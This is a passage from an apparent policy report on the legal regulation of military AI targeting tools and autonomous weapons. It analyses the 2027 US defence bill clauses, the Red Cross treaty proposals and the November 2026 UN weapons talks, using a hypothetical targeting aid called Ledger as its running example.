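A bigger gap is that the duty covers waivers but not exemptions. A service that decides its weapon is exempt from the review needs no waiver, so it has nothing to report. If the revised directive exempts more weapons, Congress will receive fewer notices even though the Pentagon is reviewing less. Adding the number and type of exemptions to the notices would fix this with little extra work.

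### Where the 2027 bills stand

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy each year. Both versions of the act for fiscal 2027 contain rules on military AI, but neither appears to have become law by early December.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version of the defense authorization bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different text in June, but on 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 on limiting debate over whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on 27 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

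Such delays are common. Since fiscal 1977, the act has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, or around mid-November. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that final votes usually come in December or January, after the two chambers negotiate a compromise. Either text could therefore still change or lose its AI clauses.

### The Senate text, clause by clause

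The main Senate clause, section 1647, begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the section as the committee reported it.

The clause turns the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a legal duty. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Pentagon would still decide what is appropriate, but a later secretary could no longer drop the standard.

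Operators must be able to supervise a weapon during its mission and to stop its use of force at any stage. The weapon must also have a way to return to manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. But each of these duties applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could build a drone without a data link and argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design. The law would be much stronger if the manufacturer had to justify leaving out the link.

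The clause on records has only the first of those qualifiers. Systems must keep their target selection data, decision logic and records of operators' actions in enough detail for later review. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could see which record the software had used and what the reviewers had opened.

Operators must also be tested regularly on identifying targets by hand and have a way to report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. The reporting requirement would help an officer who doubts a system, but it doesn't cover refusals of individual targets.

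The Senate text is looser than the current directive in one respect. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon at each stage, while Section 1647 requires approval only from the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The secretary may designate someone else instead. The Pentagon could keep its stricter rule, but the statute wouldn't require it to.

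An approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". Ledger's maker could release 78 versions in that time by retraining it every two weeks, so Congress should specify that each version must be compared with the one the officials reviewed, rather than with the previous version.

The Senate committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Kelly that supplied parts of the committee's text, would model such a repository on aviation safety reporting. The repository would include cases where a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired. For Ledger, that would mean recording wrong proposals whether officers accepted or rejected them.

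Finally, the Pentagon could not use AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* explains that the 2025 defence act only stated a policy that such weapons should stay under human control. The new clause would make a breach unlawful. It covers only the decision itself, not software used to warn a president of incoming missiles or recommend targets for retaliation.

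### Whether the Senate text covers Ledger

The duties in the Senate bill apply to autonomous weapons and to any "artificial intelligence capability", which seems to include Ledger, but the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". As with the directive, the ministry's lawyers could argue that this exception removes Ledger from the clause. The opposing lawyers would reply that, on that reading, the exception would exclude most of the AI capabilities that the clause names. Congress should add a sentence to settle this before the bill passes.

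Even if the clause covers Ledger, the system may be assigned too low a level of risk. The Senate text sorts AI capabilities into two levels. A capability is in the higher level if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission. Risk to human life counts in the test for weapons but not in the test for AI capabilities. If Ledger mistakenly proposed a few farm trucks as targets among hundreds of real launchers, the mission might still succeed, so the error might not put Ledger in the higher level even though it could kill people.

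Another exception applies to drones that finish an attack alone. The weapon may home in on a target that a person has individually designated, as long as it doesn't discriminate among possible targets. A drone that loses track of its designated truck and looks for another would therefore fall outside the exception, which seems right. But the person must designate the target before or at launch, and Ukrainian pilots do so in flight. A choice made in flight is usually better informed, so there is little reason to treat it less favourably.

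### The House text

The House bill has fewer detailed rules but a wider scope. Its section 1524 would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the committee's examples, which include operational planning, target development, the choice of munitions, and recommendations to attack. The revised directive would clearly cover Ledger. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that the revision would be a "big change".

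The revised policy would have to address human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and the means to intervene, and it would have to sort systems into categories with different constraints. The House bill leaves the content of these rules to the Pentagon, so a defence secretary who wanted few limits could comply with a short, vague policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House bill for not strengthening the requirements for human control.

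The House and Senate texts complement each other well. Applying the Senate's duties on records, testing and incidents to the systems the House names would regulate the software that now does much of the work of targeting. If negotiators instead combined the House's open-ended instruction with the Senate's exceptions, tools like Ledger could end up subject to no firm rule.

### Where the rival bills differ

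The Senate committee mostly used a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Several other bills would have set stricter limits:

| Bill | Main difference from the committee's text | Effect on a tool like Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Coons-Reed | Would exempt continuously supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable", unless Congress objects | None while an officer sends the fire orders |
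| Kelly-Subramanyam | The head of the Pentagon's testing office must certify weapons that can attack without supervision, and retest after major updates | Certification only if Ledger starts to fire by itself |
| Slotkin | Relies on three prohibitions; the secretary could waive the one on autonomous weapons if they make no more errors than trained people | None while an officer sends the fire orders |
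| Schiff | Covers semi-autonomous weapons, and names a commander who answers for each attack or class of attacks | Probably covered, with a named commander |
| Gillibrand | Senior approval and notice to Congress for lethal targeting; a new law before the Pentagon fields fully autonomous weapons; no AI in nuclear targeting | Approval and notice before use |

Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest of these bills to setting a measurable limit on errors, because it compares the system with trained people. That comparison is a useful minimum standard, but total harm also depends on how many targets the system produces.

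None of the bills limits how many recommendations an operator must validate. Just Security questions how an operator who must validate hundreds can exercise independent judgment, and finds that the bills don't address this. The Senate bills also don't systematically require the Pentagon to assess an AI system's potential harm to civilians before fielding it.

### The testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation tests weapons for the Pentagon under realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 so that the people developing a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. The Senate text would make the director's office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons and AI work against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

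If such a cut left enough money for only 100 independent trials of Ledger instead of 300, and Ledger passed them all, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most 3 percent of the time, instead of 1 percent. At 60 proposals a day, the number of wrong proposals they couldn't rule out would rise from about four a week to about 13. The law would remain fully in force, but the evidence behind each approval would be much weaker.

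The cut is only a request, and Congress controls the budget. If Congress gives the office more work, it should also fund that work. It hasn't always done so for AI. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that an earlier defence act set up an AI steering committee at the Pentagon without any dedicated staff or budget.

Congress can also weaken testing. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warned that the previous year's defence bill would roll back requirements to test whether products do what contractors promise. Legislators are therefore not reliably stricter than ministers, though when they loosen a rule, they usually have to do so in a public text.

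### Civilian law on decision support

The question of how to regulate software that only gives advice arose in hospitals well before it arose in most military headquarters. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give information or recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to "independently review the basis" of any recommendation and so not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

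Software that fails these conditions can still be sold, but it counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that software for time-critical decisions should not qualify for the exemption because clinicians may have no time in an emergency to review the basis of a recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and some police work, and Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Employers and agencies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. When software identifies a person remotely, for example from a camera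 image, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble explains that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. A European police force that used software to identify a suspect would therefore have duties under the Act that an army using Ledger would not.

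Even the civilian duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Would "can the person check the reasons?" work for targeting?

The clinical test could sort targeting tools quite well. A tool would count as decision support if an officer can check the reasons for its proposal in the time available. If not, the ministry would have to treat it as a weapon that selects targets and put it through the same reviews and tests.

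Ledger passes with its original settings, because four minutes and three full-size images let the officer see whether a vehicle has launch tubes. It fails with 30 seconds and one cropped image. Lavender, which reportedly gave officers a name and a score, would fail regardless of the time limit. A ship's gun firing at a missile six seconds away would also fail, which is reasonable because it acts alone.

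The test has two weaknesses. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can usually examine the patient or order another scan, while a targeting officer may have only the file the software used. At Minab, the outdated records probably gave the persuasive and easily checked reason that the building stood on a naval base. A military version of the test would also have to require recent information from a source the software did not use.

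The other weakness is that a displayed reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. A language model can write a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The clinical rule depends mainly on what the software shows and what its maker intends. For targeting, a ministry should measure whether officers reject more planted errors when they see the reasons, and fail the tool if they don't.

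### The case for legislation

The first argument for legislation is democratic. A decision about how far machines may go in killing people commits the whole country, so its elected representatives should make it in public. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that 75 percent of Americans in its poll agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. But the poll statement included no trade-offs, and fewer people might agree if they had to accept slower air defence or more deaths among their own soldiers.

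The procedure also falls short of the ideal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee considered its bill in closed session, so the public could read section 1647 but not hear the debate about it. Secrecy is harder to justify for a rule on who must sign an approval than for discussions of real weapons, where some is necessary.

The second argument is that a contract may not protect people outside it. Ledger's maker wants a sale and the ministry wants a useful tool, so they can agree on terms that suit both while a family near the zone bears much of the risk. Legislatures already deal with this problem when a factory pollutes a river, since its customers have little reason to pay for cleaner water downstream.

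The comparison is imperfect because the family near Ledger's zone, unlike most people who live by the river, often can't vote. Foreign civilians depend on legislators who care about them, or who fear that civilian deaths will harm soldiers and alliances. A statute could give these civilians a remedy, but US law does little, since the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from wartime combat and claims that arise in a foreign country. A fund that pays families after a wrong strike, without making them prove which person or program was at fault, would help them more than another definition of human judgment.

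### Objections

Legislation can't keep up with software that changes every two weeks, and opponents say it is too slow. But the Pentagon's policy has also changed slowly. Eleven years passed between the first version of Directive 3000.09 and the 2023 revision. Congress, by contrast, passes a defence act every year, and the 2026 act amended a reporting duty on autonomous weapons that was only a year old.

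Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves. The best answer is to set duties in the statute and leave figures to regulations. A law can require the ministry to set a maximum age for Ledger's images and to publish how it tests that limit, without fixing the age at five minutes.

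Another objection is that definitions become outdated. Section 1647's exception for homing weapons, for example, already fits Ukrainian practice badly. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that the law must anticipate technology rather than just keep up with it, but legislators are no better than anyone else at predicting how weapons will develop. They do better when they define a system by its effect. The House's phrase about software that "materially influences" decisions on force should still make sense when today's drones are obsolete, although lawyers will argue about what "materially" means.

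A harder objection to answer is that national laws will not bind rivals. According to WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, a senior US defence official told Reuters that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", and that the Pentagon needs flexibility to keep up with China and Russia. If an enemy's drones choose targets under heavy jamming and the law forbids a country's own drones to do so, the enemy gains an advantage.

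The size of that advantage depends on the limit. Keeping records, reporting failures and testing before use take money and time, but they don't slow a shot in battle, and they help an army find faults before an enemy exploits them. A minimum review time does slow a shot, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons does too when nobody can reach the weapon by radio. The Senate text consists mostly of limits that don't slow a shot, and it exempts defences against sudden attacks, so the objection has little force against it. The objection has more force against Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, which, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, would require the defence secretary to ask Congress for a law before using fully autonomous weapons. A treaty could reduce the disadvantage, but only if rivals joined and complied.

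### The five tests

Legislators know less about Ledger than its maker, the ministry or the brigade does. They can call witnesses and order tests, but they would still be guessing if they chose the distance to the nearest inhabited building themselves. They are better placed to decide who must work out that distance, from what evidence, and who must be told when it changes.

Legislators, like companies, have reason to favour limits the public notices. The prohibitions in the Senate text concern nuclear weapons, surveillance of people in the United States, and machines that kill without human judgment. Legislators also answer to voters who work in arms factories, and to families who would blame them if a limit led to soldiers' deaths.

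A legislature has the strongest claim to decide for a country's citizens. But voters can't easily hold anyone responsible for one clause in a huge defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly voted against the committee's bill although it contained his own provision. He objected to the bill's cost and to the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. The House attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility to its version. A separate law on military AI would make responsibility clearer but would be much less likely to pass.

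Congress has strong means of enforcement if it chooses to use them. The same Senate bill withholds 15 percent of one Pentagon software programme's funding until officials brief Congress on it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the bill also restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Ledger's parliament could use the first method, withholding part of the programme's budget each year until testers outside the brigade had reported how many planted errors the officers caught. It could leave the ten minutes and the 500 metres to the ministry.

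## Limits set by international law

National law gives little protection to the family near Ledger's zone if a foreign army is shelling the area. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, binds both sides in a conflict. It restricts every attack, whether a person or a program proposed the target.

### What the law already requires of an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that also requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The main rules are also part of customary law, so they bind states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

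The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature. A farm truck carrying shells qualifies by its use, but it stops qualifying once it goes back to farm work.

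Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for what counts as excessive.

The rule on precautions applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their records were out of date, which raises the question of whether they met this duty.

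These rules cover the use of Ledger even though Ledger is not a weapon. They also set a standard for how an officer approves a target, which a requirement for a "human in the loop" does not. An officer who accepts a proposal after one second has probably not done everything feasible to verify it. The standard is loose, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a brigade under fire could say it had only 30 seconds. But that excuse is much weaker if the brigade caused the rush by lowering Ledger's threshold.

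### Why some states oppose new rules

Russia has long maintained that existing law needs no additions, and the United States prefers voluntary guidelines. In 2023, the United States, Britain, Australia and four other countries proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons that based their prohibitions on existing law. Supporters of this approach argue that general rules don't become outdated with each new technology, and that the law already bans any weapon that can't be aimed at a specific military objective. A new ban might also rule out weapons that turn out to be more accurate than soldiers.

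The main weakness of the general rules is that each state applies them to its own weapons. Suppose an army wants an autonomous weapon to attack civilian trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed. Its lawyers might conclude that the trucks are military objectives because soldiers are using them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, thinks it difficult or impossible to ensure that such a weapon strikes only trucks that still qualify. No court will settle the disagreement before the strike, but a specific rule would, and manufacturers would also know what they may build.

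### What it means for a weapon to select a target

Almost every definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "select", but lawyers disagree about what it covers. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes selection as a gradual narrowing that runs through NATO's whole targeting cycle. It begins when political leaders decide which kinds of targets the military may consider, and ends when the unit carrying out an attack confirms that it has found the approved target.

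An autonomous weapon usually does only the last part of target selection. A person chooses a category, such as a type of rocket launcher, and the weapon finds a particular launcher. Sari concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that definitions should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work. This fits a tool like Ledger well, since the officer using it performs only the last step of selection.

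The division of work also affects when somebody has to verify the target. Suppose the ministry lets Ledger fire by itself. A commander activates it at 8 a.m. for four hours, and at 10:30 it finds a vehicle. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins at activation, so at 8 a.m. the commander must be satisfied that every strike Ledger might make before noon will be lawful. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, which nobody had found at 8 a.m. The commander can gather information and assess its reliability in advance, but can't finish verifying an unknown vehicle or assessing whether a strike on it would be proportionate.

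Sari's reading seems closer to the wording of the duty. Uncomfortably, it also means that if nobody can contact Ledger at 10:30, either the software does part of the verification or that part isn't done. The ICRC holds that people, not machines, must make the legal judgments. It would therefore restrict the mission so tightly that the commander can foresee anything Ledger might strike. In practice, both views are reasons for small zones and short missions. Under Sari's reading, the software's error rate at the moment of the strike is also directly relevant to whether the army met its legal duty.

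### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others.

One ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using them to firing blind. It is particularly concerned about software that continues to learn after activation and swarms whose behaviour emerges from the interactions of many drones.

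One objection to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons is that all weapons are somewhat unpredictable. Artillery shells scatter, and armies use them lawfully because they know roughly how far. An army could accept a neural network with a known error rate on the same basis. But that error rate, unlike a gun's scatter, might change if the enemy covers its launchers with hay. A workable ban would therefore need a test of how systems perform under deception, and somebody would have to decide how many errors are too many, which the ICRC's proposal doesn't specify.

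The other ban would cover weapons that target people directly. A soldier who is surrendering, wounded or unconscious is no longer a lawful target, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, someone putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like someone preparing to fire. Whether a person is a lawful target can also depend on motive, which a camera cannot detect. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain.

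This ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be narrower than it sounds. It wouldn't cover a drone that homes in on a soldier its pilot has marked, because a person chose that target. It also wouldn't cover Lavender, which marked people as targets for officers to approve. Nor would it protect a tank's crew from an autonomous weapon that targets the tank.

The restrictions on all other autonomous weapons correspond closely to the parts of an autonomy limit:

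| ICRC restriction | Part of an autonomy limit | Nearest term for Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Operating envelope | Only artillery, rocket launchers and armoured vehicles |
| Limited duration | Operating envelope | Daylight only; acceptances expire after ten minutes |
| Limited area | Operating envelope | A mapped zone of 30 by 20 kilometres |
| Limited scale | Operating envelope | A maximum number of proposals per hour |
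| No civilians or civilian objects present | Operating envelope | At least 500 metres from any inhabited building |
| Supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off | Human role | An officer accepts each target and sends the fire order |

If Ledger fired by itself, the expected number of strikes on civilian vehicles would rise in proportion to the area it covered and the time it operated. That number would be *r* × *A* × *T* × *p*, where *r* is the number of civilian vehicles resembling a target that appear per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the number of hours, and *p* is the chance that Ledger attacks any one of those vehicles. Suppose *r* is 0.02 and *p* is 1 percent. Over 600 square kilometres and ten hours, Ledger would make 1.2 wrong strikes on average. Over ten square kilometres and one hour, it would average 0.002, or one wrong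 strike per 500 missions.

In the same formula, *r* may rise a hundredfold in an afternoon if refugees start driving through the zone, and the envelope can then fail. Requiring that civilians be absent is therefore the most valuable restriction, and the hardest to satisfy on land. The ICRC points out that armies already use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, against missiles, radars and warships, and usually under supervision. Its restrictions would therefore barely affect a ship's gun but would rule out many of the uses that armies now want.

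### The November 2026 review conference

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the convention as a 1980 framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. It has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

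An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The July 2026 draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons if users can't anticipate and limit their effects, and would require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. But it criticised the draft for not banning weapons that target people, and for dropping an earlier rule that limited targets to objects that are military by nature. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

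By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

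The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

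Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the negotiating text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

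"Elaborate" was not a new word in these talks. The mandate from 2021, which United Nations (2022) reproduces, already used it, and United Nations (2025) gives the wording from 2023:

| Mandate | What states agreed or proposed to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
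| Majority proposal, November 2026 | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Adopted, November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group's task has grown from measures to elements, then to a whole instrument. The new mandate is therefore a small step forward on paper, but an instrument can be voluntary. The group will report in 2028, and the conference left the group to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States could block that recommendation too. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

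Løvold, who favours binding rules, blames both Russia and the United States. The evidence against Russia is stronger for the final night, when most of the reported objections came from Russia and the Russian chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

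### Whether the talks cover decision-support software

As an officer now uses it, Ledger almost certainly falls outside the talks. The working definition in the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, whereas Ledger waits for an officer to act. Sari likewise separates decision-support systems from weapons because at least one human decision comes between their output and any physical effect. The ICRC's treaty proposals also exclude decision-support systems.

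If the ministry changed the setting that stops Ledger from sending fire orders, Ledger and its batteries would fit the definition, even though the software and the guns are in different places. This partly answers Bondar and Mande's complaint that people read the Pentagon's definition as a definition of drones and munitions.

In their SIPRI study, Blanchard and Bruun advise examining a system's conditions of use as well as its category, which would address cases where officers approve everything the system proposes. States could follow this advice without renegotiating the definition of an autonomous weapon. They could agree, for example, that a tool counts as one if its users have no realistic opportunity to reject its proposals, and that armies must keep records that would show whether users had that opportunity. Consensus on this would be hard to reach, but such an agreement would cover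 much of the targeting software that armies already use.

### Routes outside the convention

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block it. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution calling for completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, but it can convene negotiations on a binding treaty. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

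Supportive states could also negotiate a treaty by themselves, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in March that failure in Geneva could lead to such a breakaway treaty, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. This treaty could set much stricter rules than one that Russia has to accept, but at first it would mostly bind states that already want those rules.

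Voluntary declarations are easier to agree on than treaties and can cover more. A US-led declaration on military AI from 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, explicitly includes decision-support systems. But a government can easily abandon a declaration, as Google did with its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### Whether only a treaty can stop rivals from loosening limits

Supporters of a treaty can argue that no country will keep strict limits while its rivals loosen theirs, so only a binding agreement can remove the pressure to loosen them. This argument assumes that rivals respond to each other, that they can detect treaty violations in software, and that the leading powers would join.

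As an illustration with invented scores, suppose two rival armies each choose strict or loose autonomy limits every year. Each scores 4 if both are strict, but only 2 if both are loose, because both then suffer from wrong strikes and accidental clashes. If only one is loose, it scores 5 and its strict rival scores 1. Each army scores higher with loose limits whatever the other chooses, so both choose them and score 2 instead of 4.

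A treaty can change this if each side keeps its limits strict until it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats then gains one point a year until it is caught, and loses two points a year afterwards. If *d* is the yearly chance of detection and *s* is the chance that the peace lasts another year, each side does better by keeping the treaty when *d* is at least (1 − *s*)/(2*s*). The required detection rate is about 6 percent if *s* is 90 percent, and 50 percent if *s* is 50 percent. If *s* is below a third, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. A treaty could therefore last through a calm decade even with poor inspections, but good inspections may not save it when war seems close.

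States sometimes loosen limits in response to rivals, but rivalry doesn't explain every loose limit. US officials cite China and Russia when they ask for flexibility, and jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards drones that can finish an attack on their own. Le Poidevin mentions that several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. However, Israel sped up its targeting although Hamas had nothing like Gospel or Lavender, and the Pentagon started Maven because it lacked analysts. A treaty that removed a rival's advantage would not remove those motives.

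Some strict limits also benefit a military whatever its rivals do. Without needing a treaty, the US Navy fitted Aegis with a key to prevent unwanted launches, and commanders in Iraq restricted Patriot to avoid hitting their own aircraft. The scores above therefore apply only to limits that reduce a military's speed or firepower in battle, such as a minimum review time.

Violations of limits on software are much harder to detect than violations of limits on missiles. An inspector can count launchers, but a Patriot launcher looks the same in manual mode and in auto-fire mode. A government could also show inspectors one version of a program and install another the next day. Even compliance in peacetime is weak evidence of compliance in wartime, because an officer can change the setting once fighting starts.

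Outsiders can still check whether a drone has a data link and how much fuel it can carry. Without the link, no one can supervise the drone during its flight, and the fuel limits how long it can search. Weapons that troops use in large numbers also leave wreckage, from which an investigator may recover the software. A rule that requires a data link is therefore easier to check than one that requires an officer to look at three images.

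Digital fingerprints could help investigators after a strike. Each day, Ledger's army would run its log through a program that produces a short code, the fingerprint, and deposit it with a neutral body. The code reveals nothing about the operation, but changing one entry in the log would produce a different code. If a strike later killed a farmer, investigators could confirm that the army had given them the original log. They couldn't tell whether the log was complete, or whether another unit had used software that kept no log.

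A treaty may have some effect even without inspectors. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points to the convention's ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons became widespread. The ban is a good precedent for autonomous weapons that target people, which armies don't yet use routinely, but a poor one for autonomous weapons in general, which the ICRC itself says already exist. A treaty without inspectors can also fail. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

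The weakest assumption at present is that the leading powers would join. Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate", and the United States wanted optional guidelines. China's position is less clear. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined narrowly. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, and few armies would want such a weapon.

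Treaties can influence states that don't join them. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but it almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades and at times adopted a policy close to the treaty's rules. It later loosened that policy, and in 2024 it supplied such mines to Ukraine. That suggests a breakaway treaty could make some weapons embarrassing to use in peacetime, but couldn't be relied on to prevent their use in a war that a government fears losing.

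A treaty could reduce the pressure on countries to loosen limits that put them at a military disadvantage, but it isn't the only way to keep limits strict. Countries can require tests and records without a treaty because these don't slow firing. For limits that do slow firing, a country could promise to stay strict as long as its rivals do, though it would first need a way to find out whether they were doing so.

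### How a treaty conference does on the five tests

Diplomats know little about how Ledger fails, and an international agreement that takes ten years to negotiate can't set a sensible limit on how old Ledger's images may be. They can judge broader questions, such as whether any army should let a machine hunt people, because the answers depend less on the current version of the software.

A state without advanced drones gives up little by supporting a ban on autonomous targeting, while a state with a large drone industry may lose sales and a military advantage. A rule that both kinds of state accept is therefore more credible than one that either would write alone, although it may be very vague.

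Unlike a company, ministry or foreign parliament, an international conference can include the government of the people near Ledger's zone, which gives it the best claim to legitimacy on that point. But the claim is weaker because the consensus rule lets one government overrule nearly a hundred, and because some governments care little about their own civilians.

Under international law, states are responsible for unlawful strikes and courts can try individuals for war crimes, but these rules are seldom enforced. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when an officer trusted an AI system's wrong proposal. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the UN mission's finding on Minab may never reach a judge.

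Enforcement depends mainly on states. A treaty that banned Ledger from firing on its own would work only if the ministry wrote the ban into its orders, its engineers blocked the data link and the country's courts punished anyone who removed the block. A treaty could at least require each member to take these steps and to show the others its laws and test procedures, which they can review without access to the code.

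## Standards that attach duties to levels of autonomy

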